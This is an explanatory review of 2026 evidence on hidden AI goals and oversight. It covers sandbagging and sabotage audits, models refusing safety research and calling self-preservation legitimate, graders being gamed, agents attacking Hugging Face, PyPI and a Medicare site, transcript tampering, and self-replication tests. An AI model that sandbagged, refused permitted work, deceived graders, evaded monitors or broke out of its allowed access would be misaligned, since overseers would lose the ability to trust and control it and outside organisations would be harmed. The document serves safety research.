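Training on one example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Developers may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without first detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that this may work less well on a model with its own reasons to underperform, because they built the underperformance directly into theirs. The contest also can't give a reliable detection rate, because it involved so few models and only one team of auditors.

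Auditors can examine a model's work as well as the model itself. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with a human expert playing a misaligned model. The expert carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them aiming for a wrong conclusion, which produced 12 sabotaged projects. Each of the 25 auditors examined between one and ten projects, spending up to 90 minutes on each. They had access to the code, the results and a log of the work, and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

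The auditors did little better than guessing. They gave a sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than an honest one 59% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They correctly explained a particular act of sabotage in only 17% of the cases where they had the chance. Finding one act of sabotage did not lead them to the rest. In one project, four of the five auditors fully explained one major act, but none of them noticed the other two.

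The best AI auditors probably did somewhat better than the human auditors, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% on the same comparison and fully explained 32% of the acts of sabotage. The sample was small, so its lead over the human auditors could be luck.

False alarms would make such audits hard to use. The auditors knew that half the projects were sabotaged. If they had flagged every project they thought at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged ones and wrongly flagged 31% of the rest. If a company reviewed 1,000 projects at the same rates and 10 were sabotaged, it would correctly flag about 5 projects and wrongly flag about 307.

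The experiment put the auditors at one disadvantage, because the saboteur knew the honest result before starting, while a real model might have to guess which conclusion to aim for. But auditors identified even less of the sabotage when the expert could choose which projects to attack. These results support METR's worry that poor or slanted research would be hard to notice, and they make Anthropic's evidence about motive more important.

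### Four models as research assistants

People arranged the sabotage in all these experiments, but the UK AI Security Institute also looked for sabotage that nobody had planted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with jobs such as writing training data or choosing a monitor. Some jobs would change a model's values or make it less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios that model was the one doing the work, and in others it was a different model.

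The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people read a sample of the flagged ones and judged every conversation in it to be a false alarm. In most of them, the model had given a sensible reason for an action that wasn't ideal.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They argued, for example, that a model's wish to preserve itself could be legitimate, or that an AI should not help train itself without human approval. Sonnet 4.5 once refused even to format some text for the study. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows about it and can give the job to someone else. But the refusals show that these models objected to some safety research, so indifference can't explain the absence of sabotage.

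Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have passed their tests if it would sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection. They also tested only a limited set of scenarios, on models that are now about a year old. In October 2026 the same institute reported that a newer Claude model had attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test.

In a later test by the institute, Mythos Preview also did not begin sabotage on its own, according to a summary by IST, the Institute for Security and Technology. But when researchers gave it a record of work in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage about twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly. Because the researchers had supplied the initial sabotage, this is evidence that the model is willing to go along with sabotage, not that it has a hidden goal. That willingness could still matter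 at a company where agents take over one another's unfinished work.

### Whether models can tell a test from real work

The case study measured evaluation awareness in two ways, first by counting how often models mentioned a possible test without prompting. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it didn't reason in writing and 17.1% when it did. For Sonnet 4.5 the shares were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. Many of the models that raised the possibility went on to treat the situation as real.

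The team also asked models directly which of two transcripts came from a test. On ordinary coding jobs, the models did little better than chance, and the best score was 62%. The institute had copied the tools and working environment of a real coding assistant closely enough to remove most of the clues. The models identified the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the stakes were so high.

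Better simulations may not stop a model from suspecting a test, because an opportunity to undermine safety research is suspicious in itself. But if companies give models safety research to do every day, a model that suspects a test in the simulation should suspect one in real use too. The test would then be informative even if the model suspected it.

Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. According to IST, it did so most often in situations that matter for loss of control, such as tests of whether it would resist shutdown. This share is not comparable with the 43% for Mythos 5.2, which counts only cases where a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made.

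Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, to find out whether Mythos Preview behaved better when it thought it was being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. This suggests that it wasn't hiding much worse behaviour during tests. It isn't proof, because Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that was hiding such behaviour, and it did not use the technique in the most realistic audits.

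Researchers are also trying to make tests less artificial. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that replaying real conversations with users measures misbehaviour more accurately. It also describes evidence that models trained on text about monitors and tests became better at evading monitors and received better safety scores. A good score may therefore partly reflect training on text about the test.

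### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

A developer could avoid the question of a model's motives by showing that the model is unable to scheme. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's leading model. They claimed that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic understanding of its own situation. They tested both abilities on substitute tasks and concluded that the model did not meet these requirements.

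Six outside specialists spent about four person-months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. But they think the argument falls well short of what engineers would expect for a dangerous system such as an aircraft.

Their most important objection is that severe harm may not require exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers cite two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital led to over four million unintended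 orders in 45 minutes and losses of more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm, but CrowdStrike is a convincing counterexample to DeepMind's premise. The harm came from one change that passed the normal checks, so nobody had to hide anything for long. Stealth would matter more to a model trying to falsify research for months, so the premise is more believable for slow sabotage than for sudden damage.

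The tests have gaps too. DeepMind did not rule out that Gemini was deliberately underperforming on them, and the tests of whether it understood its situation covered a narrow range of tasks. Barrett and colleagues consider the results moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities those tasks measured, but weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

The argument's scope is also unclear. DeepMind says it covers "internal deployment", without explaining whether that means a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also doesn't define severe harm or describe the supervision it relies on. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument when deciding to deploy Gemini.

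Even a flawless argument of this kind would not hold for long. The model is supposed to be safe because it lacks certain abilities, but developers keep improving one of them because customers want agents that understand their situation. Anthropic also considers its models' covert abilities weak, but Mythos Preview has occasionally succeeded at secret tasks, so Anthropic has to keep checking too.

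### Models that learn to please their grader

If training has taught a model to do whatever earns a high score, it can mislead its testers even without a secret plan. It will be honest in a test that rewards honesty, as will a model that values honesty, so testers can't tell from the results which kind of model they have.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, July 2026). They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be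 honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued.

The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Reading them mainly made it honest when it thought honesty would score well. An alignment test that plainly rewarded honesty could therefore have made this model look trustworthy.

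The team saw the same trend in trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation mark to use. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve a grader, such as users against developers. Another experiment used an open model from OpenAI that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

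None of the o3 snapshots had received safety training, so these figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The method may also work less well on newer models. When the team tried it on GPT-5.5, the model identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

The result shows how an unintended aim can arise without anyone planting it, which the auditing games can't show. It is weaker evidence for the long-term goals a takeover would need, because a model that aims only for a high score may have no goals beyond the task. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also seek approval to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding retraining, and their method doesn't distinguish the two cases.

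Correcting a model that hides a goal is difficult because it may learn only what graders reward in the situations used for the correction. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

### What a model's reasoning and internal activity reveal

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is a complete and accurate account of its thinking. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic claims only that the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step thinking about subjects it doesn't discuss in its reasoning. One piece of evidence is that the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that the original wording didn't carry a hidden message.

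This would make a complicated plot hard to hide, but not simple misconduct. Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%.

Written reasoning has still revealed things that people would otherwise have missed. During one test of research ability, Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because, in its words, a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was unprompted sandbagging, although its purpose was to conceal cheating on that one test.

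Sometimes what a model is hiding can be detected only from its internal activity. According to IST, Mythos Preview once worked out how to disguise its actions from a grader during training without writing any of this down, and Anthropic learned of it from tools that examine this activity. A newer kind of tool translates the activity into ordinary sentences. During the audit of Opus 4.6, it showed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

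Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining how a model works has proved very hard, so Anthropic's interpretability team is concentrating on tools that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going well, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

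For now, internal activity can give auditors a good reason to investigate a model, but a lack of warning signs doesn't prove that the model has no hidden goal. The false confessions in *AuditBench* and the false alarms over harmless habits also show that auditors need to check suspicious readings against the model's behavior.

### Why Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared in internal use

Anthropic's tests before internal use did not reveal the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview, which appeared only when staff gave the model real work. In one case, the model published internal code against the user's wishes. In another, a user asked it to stop a single job and it stopped others as well.

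This was because the worst incidents were rare and happened during long, complicated jobs on networked computers, which testers struggle to reproduce in a short review. Anthropic had also seen loosely similar cheating during training, but did not know whether it would carry over to real work.

None of this required the model to hide anything from its testers. The apparent cover-ups came only after the model had taken reckless steps to finish an assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of a lasting goal behind them. The tests missed ordinary overeagerness because they didn't resemble the model's actual work closely enough, and they could miss a hidden goal for the same reason.

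Anthropic now treats monitored internal use as its main protection against evaluation awareness (a model recognising a test and behaving differently), because real work isn't a test. But real work is less varied than a good set of tests and contains fewer extreme situations. The bug-planting model that Anthropic's audit missed would also have behaved well in the company's current internal use, and might have started causing harm only after staff changed the tools it worked with.

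## How long does harmful behaviour go unnoticed, and who finds it?

When tests miss a problem, people have to notice it while the model is working, and how quickly they do so matters to all three views. A hidden operation of the kind Cotra fears would have to go unnoticed for months. Anthropic relies on a few early detections to expose the rest of a model's sabotage, and a bank can query a suspicious transfer only if someone spots it in time. The first real measurements come from incidents at several organisations in 2026, where the people running the models took between three days and about seven months to find out what had happened.

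### The Hugging Face attack and the warnings before it

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, but the trouble had begun in training two months earlier. Some agents had tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach, and on 12 May one of them left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any agent with the missing file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using the board and that agents were getting online without permission. OpenAI does not describe any response.

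On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scan to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the store late on 4 July. On 5 July investigators discovered the unauthorised administrator access, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or understand what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

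The new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Some reached the internet on 8 July, and one started a new message board that evening. On 10 July agents found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and on 11 July they broke in. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several of the company's computing clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, copied credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also altered some of Hugging Face's private code, but the company never deployed the change.

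Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. By then agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests.

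On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI now had good reason to think that its own agents were the attackers, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It publicly disclosed the agents' likely role on 21 July.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue, so another alert would have helped only if they had judged it differently.

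The delay may also have made the agents worse, because training can reinforce bad behaviour that a company overlooks. The research model behind most of the attack had trained in the weeks when the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that agents became much more likely to share data they weren't supposed to over one of the training runs behind that model, and that training had reinforced their improvised collaboration.

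### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the second message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public already uses.

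Many of these agents had an impossible task. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret codes. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI didn't use a scorer that read transcripts, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

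In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". But another agent declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security).

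No agent tried to alert a human, although many recognised that the attack was wrong. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting anyone. Those agents decided that reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to reach anyone. Developers therefore can't count on at least one agent in a large group to report the others.

The agents did try to deceive, but mostly targeted automated systems. At least a fifth showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% faked part of them in small experiments. Agents also tried to get past automated security checks at both companies. Attempts to deceive people were rare and weak. In one of the clearest, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, so it remained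 a fairly good guide to their motives.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment and had unusually good access in some respects. They read unredacted reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they had only six days on site and could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July onwards. The scope excluded the signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. Most of what is known about who saw the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

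The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They checked samples by hand, so the broad story is probably right, but the percentages are less certain.

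### Four break-ins that Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which a model had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three to four months. The company told its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July and contacted the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

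All three cases arose in hacking exercises with invented targets. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

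In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages. One leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that firm's live database.

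The first search missed a fourth case. Anthropic had searched only the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and had used AI agents to search them quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found another set of runs with internet access. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

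Anthropic published its sabotage assessment of Opus 4.6 in February, when nobody knew about the January break-in. If Anthropic had known, it would have had to take the break-in into account when judging the model's character. The trouble-free weeks of public use that reassured METR are still some evidence of safety, since the break-in involved an unfinished version in a test.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that Anthropic's models had not often attacked outsiders, but much weaker evidence about sabotage inside the company, because a model can ruin an experiment without going online.

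Anthropic had mainly monitored its staff's coding agents. For tests, especially those run by outside partners, automated reviewers generally read only a sample of transcripts, after the run had ended. Some hacking runs lasted more than 30 hours, so even a careful review at the end would have come too late to prevent the harm. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

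Researchers recreated the worst case as a simulation to see whether it was a fluke. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do to a real company.

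In other experiments, researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had been unable to recognise the internet by showing separate copies of the model one piece of evidence from the incident at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps during the incident. The evidence was easy to interpret, but the model had interpreted it in whatever way allowed the exercise to continue.

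Telling Mythos 5 plainly that a server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route every time, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to attack only the listed targets stopped the model 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour job may therefore give little protection by the end.

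METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It will have at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. Its access will be much broader than at OpenAI.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered misbehaviour in its own test much sooner, after about three days. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

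In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files containing harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

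On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They learned of the attack only because the agent had sent its traffic by an unusual route, as AISI had no live monitoring for bad behaviour during the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had judged this an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

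Unlike most of the deception in the Hugging Face attack, this was aimed at people. The agent's motives were also harder to determine, because AISI could see only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller model. The Record reports that this smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI thought this supported the interpretation that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The apparent refusal is some evidence for that, but a summarising model could also refuse because the subject sounded dangerous.

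In October AISI published the results of replaying the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often justified attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but also said more often that they were being tested.

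Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, although Mythos 5 stood out. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This seems right for Mythos 5, because its claims to be in a simulation had little to do with the evidence. The recommendation would be harder to apply to a model with good reason to think nobody could get hurt.

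### Three months before the Australian government knew

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

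The agent copied some non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. The deputy prime minister said the data was "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. The direct harm was small, but nobody in Australia had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told the Australians four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that a government agency uses for security tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived and three months after the breach.

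Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that he criticised the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them that week. An Australian inquiry will examine why the country's security agencies missed the breach and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

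### Who noticed, and what gave the models away

The dates in the table are from 2026, and the last column gives the main way in which oversight failed.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Discoverer | Harm | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 19–20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | Code run on 41 servers; credentials, internal data and source code taken | People misjudged the warnings |
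| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | Break-ins at outside organisations | A search missed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic's review | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Nobody checked the safeguard |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic's review | Malicious package on 15 systems, one firm's database entered | Nobody checked the safeguard |
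| Anthropic's internal research model | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic's review | One company's application entered | Nobody checked the safeguard |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | None found | Nobody rechecked the safeguard |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's review | Non-public but not personal data taken | Security checks missed it |

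Most of the cases involve more than one failure. The January break-in, for example, happened because nobody had checked that the test was sealed off, and it remained unknown after July because the first search was in the wrong place. Anthropic also misjudged its models' behaviour when it first described it as an honest mistake. At OpenAI, people saw important parts of the problem in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but they treated it as a fault to repair or an odd feature of the test and did not ask what the same agents would try next.

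In these cases, nobody who understood the danger found it impossible to stop. OpenAI found the breach but waited four weeks before emailing the Australian government, and during that time the people who needed to secure the website did not know about it. This delay doesn't fit any of the usual failures of oversight.

None of the seven cases was first discovered by a live monitor of the models' behaviour. Hugging Face found an intruder on its own servers. The alerts at OpenAI and AISI came from security tools that look for strange network activity by people or programs. Such tools are useful against an agent that scans a network or sends data through Tor, but they would give much less warning of an agent that uses only its normal permissions, as an agent falsifying research inside its own company could.

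Searches of old transcripts found the other five. Several of these searches began because another organisation had disclosed its own problems. OpenAI was able to compare its own alert with Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic's work with METR then exposed the January case. A company that keeps an incident secret can therefore delay discoveries at other organisations.

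Victims could not be relied on to notice that a model had entered their systems. Hugging Face is the only organisation known to have noticed by itself, and it faced hundreds of agents at once. The Australian government and the two companies that Anthropic reached each faced a much smaller attack.

These times probably understate how long harmful behaviour goes unnoticed, because the table can include only incidents that someone eventually found. If Anthropic had not prepared files for METR, its longest known delay would be under four months instead of seven.

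### What the delays say about models in ordinary use

These incidents are weak evidence that products on sale have hidden goals, because they all involved tests or internal agents with fewer safeguards than customers get, and in most of them the task was to break into something. Safeguards can make a large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents taking ExploitGym with the instructions and tools of its commercial coding product were less than 1% as likely to attack systems outside the test. Anthropic found that the filters in Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked its three main incidents.

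The agents' motives were mostly visible as well. They wrote that they wanted to trick a scorer, or that a task was impossible and they would cheat. A model with a hidden goal would presumably write less about it, so we can't infer from these transcripts how many such models exist.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the incidents as products of artificial tests. The Medicare agent was researching public spending, the sort of job people give agents every day. And Mythos 5's reasoning was not a reliable record of what it knew. When researchers interrupted the Anthropic incident and asked about possible harm, the model admitted the possibility 13% of the time. It did so 27% of the time when they told it that its answer was a private note its operators would not read. The effect is modest, but it suggests that what the model wrote depended partly on who it thought would read it.

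Customers' safeguards also offer little protection when an agent works inside an AI company. OpenAI acknowledges that research systems often lack them, and the attack on Hugging Face came from such a system. The comparison with commercial products is therefore reassuring mainly to customers.

The same incidents are strong evidence that people can miss or misjudge bad behaviour for weeks even when a model leaves it in plain view. Anyone at OpenAI who opened the message board could have seen agents discussing how to cheat. An agent with a hidden goal would be harder to notice, so the delays in the table are closer to a minimum for such an agent than to a typical figure. The incidents also weaken Anthropic's argument that a few clear detections would end a plot. At OpenAI, three separate warnings led to repairs and one short pause, and the agents still broke into another company.

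These organisations monitored little in the first half of 2026 and now monitor much more. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Within about two and a half weeks, OpenAI disclosed the two October cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring, whereas the Medicare breach took three months to disclose. Both companies have probably become faster at finding reckless agents that break rules openly.

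A monitor can catch a known incident much more easily than an unfamiliar one, because its designers know what to look for. Even with that advantage, one of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 case. Slow detection is also a problem. AISI had the shortest delay of any organisation running the models, about three days, but the agents at Hugging Face needed only 13 hours to spread from one server to several clusters.

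## Can the damage be stopped and undone once it is found?

Even the longest delays in discovery in 2026 did limited harm, because the agents had already finished their runs or someone could still switch them off. Late discovery matters much more when the harm keeps growing or nobody can end it. For example, a fault that costs $100,000 a day for ten years costs about $365 million in total, while one that costs $10 million a day for two days costs $20 million.

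In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) judge incidents by persistence as well as severity. Severity is how many people an incident affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has started. They compare such harm to a row of falling dominoes, because people can stop an incident partway and still be unable to repair the damage already done, just as stopping the dominoes doesn't stand the fallen ones up again.

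They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to stop. For example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. Engineers eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

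Stix and colleagues put the line between the first two degrees at about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. None of the 2026 AI incidents described so far is known to have cost close to that much, so all of them count as deviations.

The team searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of those were bounded and four ended in extinction. The method uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so it can't show cases where the two differ. For example, an escaped copy that does nothing harmful for years would be very persistent but hardly severe, until it changed its behaviour. The team also left out gradual disempowerment, which could be permanent without killing anyone.

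### A copy running where its developer can't reach it

A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but not a copy on someone else's. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues in 2025, covers four abilities a model would need to set up and maintain such a copy: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting its weights out, installing itself on new machines, and running there for a long time. The AI Security Institute found that models at the time were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

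Models have since become much better at installing copies. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single instruction to break into a server with one easy flaw and set up a working language model there, along with the software it needs to act as an agent. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on one data-centre chip, also succeeded 33% of the time.

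The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' computers. The Qwen model would receive whatever instructions the first model gave it, but not any hidden goals the first model had learned in training. To preserve those goals, a model would have to steal its own weights and find enough hardware to run them.

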